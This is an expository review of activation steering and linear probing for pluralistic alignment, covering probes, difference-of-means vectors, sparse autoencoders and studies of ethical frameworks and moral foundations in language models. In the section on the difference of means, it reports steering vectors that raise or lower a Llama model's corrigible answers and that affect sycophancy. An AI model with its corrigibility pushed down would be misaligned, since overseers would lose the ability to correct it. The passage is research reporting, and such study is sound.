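# Finding and steering value representations in language models for pluralistic alignment

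## What pluralistic alignment asks for, and how a model's activations can be read and changed

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting every system to one averaged preference. For example, people who agree on the engineering of nuclear power can still disagree about whether a country should build new plants. Someone who puts the climate first may want many, someone who distrusts centralised industry may want none, and someone who lives near a proposed waste site may care mostly about who bears the risk.

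Developers usually train chat models on human ratings of their answers, and the standard procedure fits the model to the average rater. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues objected in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that this treats disagreement between people as noise, when it carries information about what they value. Some researchers look for a remedy in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They search for patterns that go with a moral concept, an ethical theory or a cultural outlook, then alter the activations to shift the answer toward a requested value.

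### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues separated three things that people might mean by a pluralistic model.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a query. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable when the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or when a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. The window $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable answers to a query $x$. Asked about nuclear power, the model should present the case for building plants, the case against, and the positions that depend on cost or on where the waste goes. If the window wrongly includes an unreasonable answer, the output creates a false balance between that answer and the reasonable ones.

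A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from a requested perspective. Its response $M(x,a)$ to a query $x$ must be consistent with, or follow from, the requested attribute $a$, which may be a culture, a school of thought or a single value. If a user asks about nuclear power from the view of someone who prioritizes future generations, the answer should follow from that priority, whether it favors or opposes nuclear power.

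A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $y$ is an answer, $g$ the reference group, and $M$ and $H$ stand for model and humans. If half of a country's residents favour new plants, about half of the model's sampled answers should too. Wu and Bodhwani constructed a case in which this goes wrong out of sight: two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the model swaps the two groups, and the overall average still matches perfectly.

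Activation steering applies mostly to the steerable form. A researcher adds a vector to the model's activations in place of the attribute $a$, and the model should then answer from the value that the vector represents. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classes cultural alignment and personalisation as steerable, since both fit answers to a particular group or user. One could build the other forms from steered answers, either by merging one answer per perspective into an overview or by sampling perspectives in proportion to their share of a population. Both methods would carry over any flaws in the individual steered answers.

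The hardest requirement is that the steered answers represent the perspective faithfully. If a vector changes a model's answer on nuclear power, we know only that the model responds to the vector, and the new answer may still be a caricature of the perspective. Wu and Bodhwani included a paper in their map of the field only if it compared its model with the judgments of an actual human population. Twenty-nine papers qualified, some in more than one category, giving 4 entries for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. Their map would exclude a study that checks its steered answers against a textbook description of utilitarianism, though they add that exclusion is not a judgment of a work's importance.

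Ordinary post-training appears to make models less pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions trained further to follow instructions or to please raters. They used multinational survey questions and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions of answers coincide. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51 after the further training. The distance on these questions also rose for all the other models, though for GPT-3 sometimes by as little as 0.01. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) later found that instruction tuning also makes a model worse at taking on a requested subjective judgment, while purely pretrained models steer better but follow instructions poorly. Methods that act after training and leave the weights unchanged could therefore be useful. They would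 not settle which perspectives a developer should offer, and Sorensen and colleagues warned that broad attributes risk "flattening" the people they are supposed to represent.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the process as a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer takes in the current list, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

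$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f_l\big(h^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the list at layer $l$, and $f_l$ is everything the layer computes, including the information it takes from earlier tokens. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the text. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer adds to the stream, so whatever enters at one layer stays there unless a later layer removes it. A researcher who adds a vector at layer 13 therefore changes the input to layer 14 and every layer after it. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single entry in the list to represent fairness, so researchers look for a direction, a combination of entries along which some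 property of the text varies.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept, even one as loose as fairness, corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats this hypothesis as the theoretical basis for steering. The idea draws heavily on work with word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The early evidence was mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

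Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, on which they represent only some that way. The strong version is false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply to a failed experiment that the property tested is not one of those represented as directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the property and the data.

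Whether a linear classifier can read a property from a model's activations may depend on how the property is defined. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations. Their linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when trained to identify black and white pieces, but 99% when trained to identify "my piece" and "your piece". The same could be true of values. If a search for "conservative" fails, the model might have no such direction, or it might distinguish the same texts by a different property.

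Lee and colleagues cite an experiment that found a liberal–conservative direction in three models of about 7 billion parameters, most clearly in their middle layers. They also report that models tend to represent a factual relation linearly when its terms often appear together in the training data, as countries and capitals do, but not when they rarely do, as with companies and chief executives. If the same is true of values, outlooks that are rare in the training text would be the hardest to find as directions. This is a guess, because that finding covers only facts.

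Calling a property "linear" can mean three things. The activations for paired inputs may differ by roughly the same vector, a simple classifier may be able to read the property, or adding a vector may change it. An earlier theoretical result unifies the three under a suitable way of measuring angles, but Lee and colleagues stress that it holds only for the last layer, and most experiments get their best results in the middle layers. Researchers therefore have to test whether a property they can read at the layers they steer can also be changed there.

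### Reading a property: the linear probe

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and estimates whether the text has some property. The linear kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ a single number, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build a probe for unfairness, a researcher runs a model on texts with the labels "unfair" and "fair", saves the activations at one layer, fits $w$ and $b$ to predict the labels, and measures accuracy on texts that the probe has not seen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to find out what each layer contributes. In the networks they examined, classes became easier to separate the deeper they looked.

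An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain the information in linear form. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from whether the model uses the information to produce its answer, which a probe alone cannot determine. The probe may also have learned to detect the word "cheated" instead of unfairness, if that word appears more often in the unfair texts.

### Changing a property: the difference of means

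To change an answer, researchers usually start from contrast pairs, inputs that differ, ideally, only in the property of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used two-option questions. One member of each pair ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour, the other with the letter of its opposite. They recorded the activation at that letter and averaged the differences over all $N$ pairs:

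$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The second formula describes the intervention. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layer with $h'$. The vector $v$ is the steering vector, and the number $\alpha$ is its strength. A negative $\alpha$ moves the activation in the opposite direction.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two texts that express a value give (3, 1) and (2, 2), and their counterparts that reject it give (1, 1) and (0, 2). The positive mean is (2.5, 1.5) and the negative mean is (0.5, 1.5), so their difference is $v = (2, 0)$. Adding $v$ at strength 0.5 changes the activation (1, 1) to (1, 1) + 0.5 · (2, 0) = (2, 1).

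The same four points show why a probe's weights are a different kind of thing from a steering vector. The probe that leaves the widest gap between the groups has $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -3$. It scores both positive points at +1 and both negative points at −1, so it detects the difference perfectly. But steering along (1, 1) would also raise the second entry, which never differs between the paired texts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general reason. Changing the coordinates of the activations with a matrix $A$, so that $h$ becomes $Ah$, turns a steering vector $v$ into $Av$ but a probe's weights $w$ into $A^{-\top}w$. For example, measuring the second entry in units ten times smaller leaves $v$ at (2, 0) but changes $w$ to (1, 0.1). The angle between $v$ and $w$ depends on the choice of units, so neither can simply be read off from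 the other, and a direction that detects a value need not steer the model toward it.

Subtracting means is not the only way to get a vector. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared it with the weights of a trained classifier and with principal component analysis, which picks the direction of greatest variation. They proved that the mean difference minimises

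$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{+} - h^{-} - v \rVert^2,$$

the average squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner. The proof is short, because the derivative vanishes exactly where $v$ equals the expected difference. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference brought accuracy on questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, to 90%. The classifier's weights reached 82% and the principal component of the differences 68%.

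The theorem concerns distances between activations and does not guarantee a better answer. It also takes the pairs as given, so if every text in favour of duty is more formal than its partner, the optimal vector will include formality.

Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked, but not equally well for every behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), adding the vector should have raised the probability of the sycophantic answer but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. General knowledge scores hardly changed at these steering strengths, but stronger steering made free-form text worse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies another weakness, which is that the method adds the same amount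 however much of the behaviour is already present. In the small example, a strength of 0.5 moves (3, 1), which already expressed the value, to (4, 1), beyond any point in the data.

### Splitting activations into features: the sparse autoencoder

Probes and mean differences require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead take in unlabelled activations and produce a long list of candidate features. They address a problem called superposition. A network seems to need directions for far more properties than its activations have entries, and it can fit them in by letting the directions overlap slightly, as long as few are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a simple linear readout has to recover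 every feature.

An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, with the symbols adapted to those above,

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i c_i f_i .$$

The rows $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ are the dictionary, and each of them is a feature with its own direction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most coefficients $c_i$ vanish. Training minimises

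$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which keeps most of them at zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. To steer with a feature, a researcher uses $f_i$ as the vector $v$ in $h' = h + \alpha v$.

Features have no labels at first, so Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe the texts on which each feature was active. They then had a model use that description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. A feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. For the first five features in one layer, the scores ranged from −0.11 (for "actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57, and "words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. On average, the features still scored better than individual neurons, though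 the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

Dictionaries have since grown to millions of features, too many to check by hand. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model label 36,864 features of a small model, each from the 16 contexts where it was most active. A name such as "fairness" on an SAE feature is thus a machine-written summary of the texts that activate it most, and its weaker activations may have to do with something else. The same caution applies to any value feature, meaning any direction or SAE feature that someone says represents a value, an ethical framework or a culture.

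### How steering developed

By 2016 image researchers were changing pictures by adding a "smile" vector to a network's internal state, and in 2020 the Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to adjust a language model's activations. In August 2023 *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs no classifier. It subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations on a new text. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it. Cunningham and colleagues published their sparse autoencoders the following month. In October *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider field and applied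 such methods to honesty and power-seeking. In December Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of prompt pairs instead of using one, to reduce noise. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic amplified a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and its text turned to the bridge. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists later variants that change an activation without changing its length, or remove an unwanted direction. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so most work on values uses open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the largest current systems.

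### Which values researchers look for

Researchers have to specify the values before they can build contrast pairs. They mostly borrow their lists from psychology, survey research and moral philosophy, where scholars still dispute how well some of these lists apply across cultures.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct intuitive concerns. The usual five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. In American samples, liberals tend to rest their judgments on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly.

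In his theory of basic values, Shalom Schwartz identifies ten broad goals that people in many countries recognise, including security, tradition, achievement, power, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbours such as benevolence and universalism are easy to pursue together and goals on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and work since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. They map each country by its respondents' averages on these axes.

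Deontology and utilitarianism are theories of what people ought to do, whereas the other schemes describe what people care about. A utilitarian judges an act by its consequences for everyone's well-being. A deontologist holds that duties and rights can require or forbid an act even when violating them would do more good. On nuclear power, a utilitarian would add up the expected deaths, emissions and costs of each energy source, while a deontologist might first ask whether anyone may impose the risk of an accident on neighbours who never agreed to it.

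## Probing studies: can ethical frameworks be read from a model's activations?

Researchers test whether a model represents ethical theories by fitting linear probes to its activations on texts with moral labels, usually at every layer. The standing objection is that a probe may have learned the dataset's wording instead of the moral distinction.

### The wording objection

An early version of the worry was that a probe can memorise its labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task in which every word in a corpus gets a random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. The paper defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In tests on identifying parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe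 with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with a hidden layer could have learned almost any labelling, which is one argument for linear probes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property being probed. That inference seems unreliable for moral texts, because a probe that has only learned to detect the word "cheated" can still do well on the true labels and badly on random ones, which gives it high selectivity.

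A more direct test is to train a second classifier on the text alone. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this for probes that detect harmful requests. In the first set of prompts, harmful and harmless requests used the same alarming words, as in a question about killing a person and one about killing a Python process (a running program). On this set, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On a second set, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. The probes therefore detected something beyond the words, though part of it was the appearance of harm.

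*Structured but Silent* (2026) used requests with deliberately misleading wording to test probes that detect which capabilities a request calls for. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy fell from 94% on ordinary requests to 60% on misleading ones, while a word-count classifier fell further, from 83% to 39%. High accuracy on moral texts is hard to interpret without a comparison of this kind.

### Five frameworks from one benchmark

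The most extensive attempt to probe for ethical theories is *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, March 2026), which examines whether models represent ethical frameworks separately or reduce them all to one dimension of acceptability. Xu et al. took their scenarios from ETHICS, a 2021 benchmark with separate tasks for five frameworks, and turned each task into questions with two possible answers, (A) or (B).

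| Framework | What the prompt presents | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | A scenario and an excuse | Should this scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenarios | Which is preferable? |
| Virtue ethics | A behaviour and a character trait | Does the behaviour reflect the trait? |
| Justice | A scenario | Is it just? |
| Commonsense morality | A scenario | Is it morally acceptable? |

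None of the prompts names a framework, because Xu and colleagues did not want to measure how well a model follows an instruction to "use deontology". The deontology probe learns to predict the benchmark's answer to a deontology question rather than to detect whether the model is reasoning like a deontologist.

The six models had between 4 and 72 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, two sizes of Qwen-2.5 (7B and 72B) and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each framework at each layer, using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

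In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy and the utilitarianism probe 84%. The deontology probe peaked early, around layer 30 of 80, while the commonsense probe improved steadily with depth. In smaller models, accuracy levelled off by about layer 20, with peaks of roughly 83% to 93%. Probes on Gemma, a base model, were 80% to 90% accurate, so they do not depend on instruction tuning.

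Xu and colleagues suggest that models encode static patterns of character more readily than judgments that depend on outcomes. But the virtue probe's score may instead reflect an imbalance in the test answers. In a sample of ETHICS virtue items that Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, 88.3% had the same answer. If Xu and colleagues' test items were similarly imbalanced, a classifier that always gave the most common answer would score close to the virtue probe.

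### What uneven transfer shows

The main experiment tests each probe on the other frameworks. For example, a probe trained on deontology items is tested on virtue and justice items. The results form a 5×5 matrix of accuracies, with each probe's accuracy on its own framework on the diagonal. Xu and colleagues computed the matrix at 65% of each model's depth, where probes transferred best between frameworks in all six models.

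The five probes in Llama-3.3-70B cannot all be reading the same direction. If they had all found a single good/bad dimension, each would sort the other frameworks' items nearly as well as its own. Instead, the scores in the matrix are uneven. The deontology probe scores 0.67 on virtue, while the commonsense probe scores 0.51 on justice, which is about chance.

That is weaker than showing that the model represents each theory separately. A virtue item can pair a lie with the trait "dishonest", and the right answer is yes because the trait fits, even though the act is not good. A probe that detected moral goodness perfectly would fail on such items. The tasks differ so much that *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), a study of a model trained to give moral judgments, scored them differently. It scored utilitarianism by whether the model ranked two actions correctly, and virtue by whether the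 model got all five examples in a near-identical group right. Xu and colleagues argue that surface cues would have produced uniform transfer. That is true of cues shared across the whole benchmark, but cues specific to each task would produce an uneven matrix like theirs.

Models may also have a good/bad dimension alongside whatever the separate probes picked up, and it need not be purely moral. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya found that some models mix moral goodness with grammatical correctness, so a sentence's moral value affects how the model represents its grammar more than it should by human standards. Removing the direction associated with morality corrected this.

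The probes' confidence also stayed high when they failed. Xu and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy, which exceeded 0.4 in bad cases. For example, a probe with 95% confidence and 51% accuracy has a gap of 0.44. They take this as a sign that the frameworks share enough features to produce confident wrong answers. The gap could also arise because linear classifiers give extreme probabilities to any activation far from their boundary, whether or not it resembles the training data.

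The pattern of failures differed between model families. Virtue was isolated from the other frameworks in the Qwen models at both 7B and 72B. In the DeepSeek model, the commonsense probe failed on every other framework. Xu and colleagues tentatively connect this failure with Chinese philosophical traditions. That explanation seems unlikely, since Qwen is also Chinese and behaves differently, and DeepSeek built this model by further training a Qwen base.

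### When two probes disagree

Xu and colleagues then asked whether disagreement between probes goes with unstable answers. They ran the deontology and utilitarianism probes on the same scenario and computed a conflict score,

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|.$$

Here $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the two probes assign to the positive answer, and $c$ is a probe's confidence, which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty. If the deontology probe gives 0.95 and the utilitarianism probe 0.10, the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, and

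$$C = 0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68.$$

If the utilitarianism probe had given 0.55 instead, its confidence would be 0.1 and the score would drop to 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04. Because the score uses the lower of the two probes' confidences, it stays low unless both are high.

They drew scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the scores, had the model answer each one ten times at a high sampling temperature, and measured the entropy of its choices. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.47 when they split nine to one, and 1 when they split evenly. Higher conflict correlated with higher entropy in all three models for which they report correlations: $r$ = 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

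These correlations are modest, with conflict accounting for about 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. The figures for Mistral and Llama are based on 62 scenarios each, and Llama's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.53. Using only scenarios with the highest and lowest conflict scores also tends to make a correlation larger than it would be across all scenarios.

The utilitarianism probe was trained to pick the better of two scenarios, and the deontology probe was trained to judge one scenario with an excuse. Whichever task an item comes from, at least one probe is therefore applied to a type of question it wasn't trained on, and the transfer results show that probes are often confidently wrong on such questions. A high disagreement score might mean that two ethical considerations pull the model in different directions, but it might equally mean that one probe is unreliable on that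 task.

### The authors' later checks

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further experiments on their probes and reported the results in the paper's limitations section. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. A probe's predictions about an ethical judgment should not depend on how the scenario is phrased, so they conclude that their probes rely partly on how the benchmark items are constructed.

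In a second check, they steered the model by pushing its activations along a probe direction. This changed how often the model chose option A over option B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. That may be because the probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce "A" or "B", and the label for utilitarian items was the letter of the better scenario. A probe could score well on these items by reading the letter that the model was about to give. Xu and colleagues had randomised which scenario came first, which prevents a probe from scoring well by always guessing the same letter but does not prevent it from reading the model's upcoming answer.

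The third problem is that they did not control for scenario difficulty. A convoluted or ambiguous scenario could make the two probes disagree and also make the model's answers vary, even if neither effect causes the other. They propose checking whether the correlation persists after controlling for how unlikely the text is under the model and how close the model's two options are to a tie.

Xu and colleagues maintain that the layer-by-layer curves, the uneven transfer and the overlap between frameworks are still valid as descriptions. That is fair if they are read as descriptions of probes trained on ETHICS. Linear classifiers can predict the benchmark's answers from the activations, probes for different tasks are not interchangeable, and in three models probe disagreement is associated with less consistent answers. The claim that models have distinct subspaces for deontology, justice and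 the rest is not supported as stated, because differences between the tasks could produce the same matrix. There is also no evidence that a conflict between frameworks causes the unstable answers, and the steering check counts against using these directions to change moral judgment.

A better dataset would vary the framework and keep the form of the question fixed, as *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) does by pairing each of two styles of moral reasoning with both approval and disapproval. Huang and colleagues instead probed for the framework in the model's own reasoning. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B work through dilemmas in four steps, with instructions that avoided words such as "duties" and "consequences". Another language model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step, and they used a linear probe to predict that division from the activation at the end of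 the step. The probe's error was 22% below the baseline for Llama and 17% below for Qwen.

This probe comes closer to reading an ethical framework than one that predicts benchmark answers. But it uses the activation after the model has written the step, so if the step contains the word "duty", the activation will probably reflect it. The baseline predicted the usual mix of theories at each step. A classifier given only the written text would have been a stronger baseline.

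### Six moral foundations in one space

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) examines the intuitive concerns of Moral Foundations Theory rather than theories of right action. It focuses more on how the probes' directions relate to each other than on whether the probes succeed. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small 16-layer base model from the research institute Ai2. For each of six foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty), a language model wrote 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Training one probe per foundation at each layer gave 96 directions.

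Every foundation's probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but this is weak evidence because there were so few test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson notes that even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The probes also scored at least 94% at the very first layer, where a model has done little more than look up the words. Vocabulary may therefore be nearly enough to tell these moral sentences from their partners, despite an automatic keyword filter.

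The cosines between the six directions should be near 1 (almost the same direction) if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and near 0 (almost at right angles) if it treated the foundations as unrelated. From layer 6 onward, where the directions changed little when Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training sentences, the mean cosine was between 0.23 and 0.27, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The foundations therefore have clearly different directions, but these share a component.

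Any six contrasts between loaded and neutral text might share a component, so the study repeated the procedure with six non-moral properties, including tense, sentiment and grammaticality. Their mean cosine was 0.013, so the shared moral component is probably not a by-product of the method. This low value depended on pairing each sentence with its own neutral match. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with a single common set of neutral sentences, the mean cosine rose to 0.53, higher than for the moral foundations. The shared moral component could still be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than their neutral partners, and the study has no control that separates moral content from emotional charge.

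Moral Foundations Theory separates care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. The directions did not split this way at any layer, and the most frequent pairing was care with sanctity, at 10 of the 16 layers. Six foundations can be split into two sets of three in ten ways, and the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth. This is weak evidence against the theory's grouping, because with only ten possible splits, even the best fit would have had a $p$-value of 0.10. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds distinct directions for the foundations, but reports that their geometry agrees with human moral perception.

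Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the two relevant foundation directions accounted for 12% of a dilemma direction, compared with 4% for foundations not involved in the dilemma. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as a representation of moral tension itself, but also attributes much of it to a difference in style between short statements and narrative scenarios. Some of it must also be noise, because there were only 16 training pairs per dilemma type.

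The comparison most relevant to the wording objection uses the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 and an independent set of scenarios, the Moral Foundations Vignettes. For each foundation, the direction from the vignettes and the direction from the original sentences had a cosine between 0.07 and 0.21. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive values as evidence that the directions belong to the model and not to one dataset. But they are well below the mean cosine of 0.41 that the same method gave between *different* foundations within the original dataset. "Care" in one dataset thus resembles "care" in the other less than it resembles the other foundations in its own. Part of the gap is an artefact, because five vignettes per foundation give noisy directions and a common neutral baseline inflates the similarity within a dataset. Even so, a direction labelled "care" seems to depend heavily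 on who wrote the sentences.

### What a probe alone can establish

Even when a probe is accurate, the model may not have learned the distinction. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, proved that a large enough set of random features also permits an accurate linear readout. In their simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough. The trained network differed in the reverse prediction, where the underlying quantities explained 99% of the variation in its features, compared with about 20% for the untrained network. They worked with simulations and vision models, but language models can also be checked by running the same probe on the model before training. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson found that moral probes were at chance (51%) before training and reached 97% within 5,000 training steps, so random features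 do not explain their success.

Text-only baselines, paraphrases and independent datasets can narrow down what the probe has detected. A failed probe is less informative, since the model may encode the information at another layer or in a form that no linear classifier can use.

High probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. Huang and colleagues could read ethical frameworks best at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen, but they estimated that steering would have the largest effects at layers 6 and 1, respectively. They made this estimate by altering stored activations without letting the model continue from them, so it does not show which layers are best for steering, only that probe accuracy is a poor guide to them. Reblitz-Richardson injected the foundation directions into the 7-billion-parameter model while it ran, and each one shifted the text toward its own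 foundation, more so at higher strengths. But the experiment included no random directions for comparison, and the largest effects came at strengths that take the activations well outside their normal range.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a 2026 workshop paper on 13 open-weight models, found that each of six moral systems has its own direction within a small shared subspace for endorsement. But when the researchers intervened, one system's direction could largely substitute for another's.

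## Moral foundations as vectors and sparse features

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues built a vector for each foundation in Moral Foundations Theory, checked it on human-written text, broke it down into sparse-autoencoder features, and steered models with both the vectors and the features. The current version of the paper covers seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and the post-trained version of each, for a total of 14 open-weight models.

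### From vignettes to vectors

Yu and colleagues started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of someone doing something wrong, sorted by the foundation they violate. In one Care item, a girl laughs at a classmate who forgets her lines in a school play. The researchers had a language model write more items in the same style, which gave them over 200 per category, and human experts reviewed the results. A sixth category, social norms, served as the control. It covers breaches of convention, which psychologists distinguish from breaches of morality.

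The vector for foundation $k$ at a given layer is a difference of means, scaled to length 1:

$$v_k = \frac{m_k - m_S}{\lVert m_k - m_S \rVert}.$$

$m_k$ is the mean activation at the last token of that foundation's vignettes, and $m_S$ is the corresponding mean for the social-norm vignettes. Subtracting $m_S$ removes what is common to short sentences about people behaving oddly in public. It also makes emotional charge a less likely explanation than it was in Reblitz-Richardson's study. A sentiment tool did not rate the moral vignettes as consistently more negative than the social-norm ones, although Loyalty items were more positive than Authority items.

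Because the vignettes describe violations, the Care vector points from unconventional conduct toward cruelty. The vector represents cruelty as a topic, and a model could represent that topic strongly without giving care any special weight in its judgments.

Using social norms as the common control also makes the five vectors more similar to one another. Suppose the mean activations for social norms and the five foundations were all equally far apart. Social norms, Care and Fairness would form an equilateral triangle, so the Care and Fairness vectors, which both start at social norms, would be 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding one unit of the Care vector would also move the activation half a unit in the Fairness direction, even though the model represented the two foundations distinctly.

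### How well the vectors sort Reddit posts

Vectors built from tidy vignettes might fail on ordinary writing, so Yu and colleagues tested them on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation, keeping only posts with a single, high-confidence label. They scored each post by its projection onto the vector, $s = v_k \cdot h$, and tested whether posts about a foundation such as Sanctity scored higher on that foundation's vector than social-norm posts did.

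They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one would have to shift the scores of one group to reproduce the distribution of the other. Dividing by the spread within the groups makes models comparable:

$$\widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

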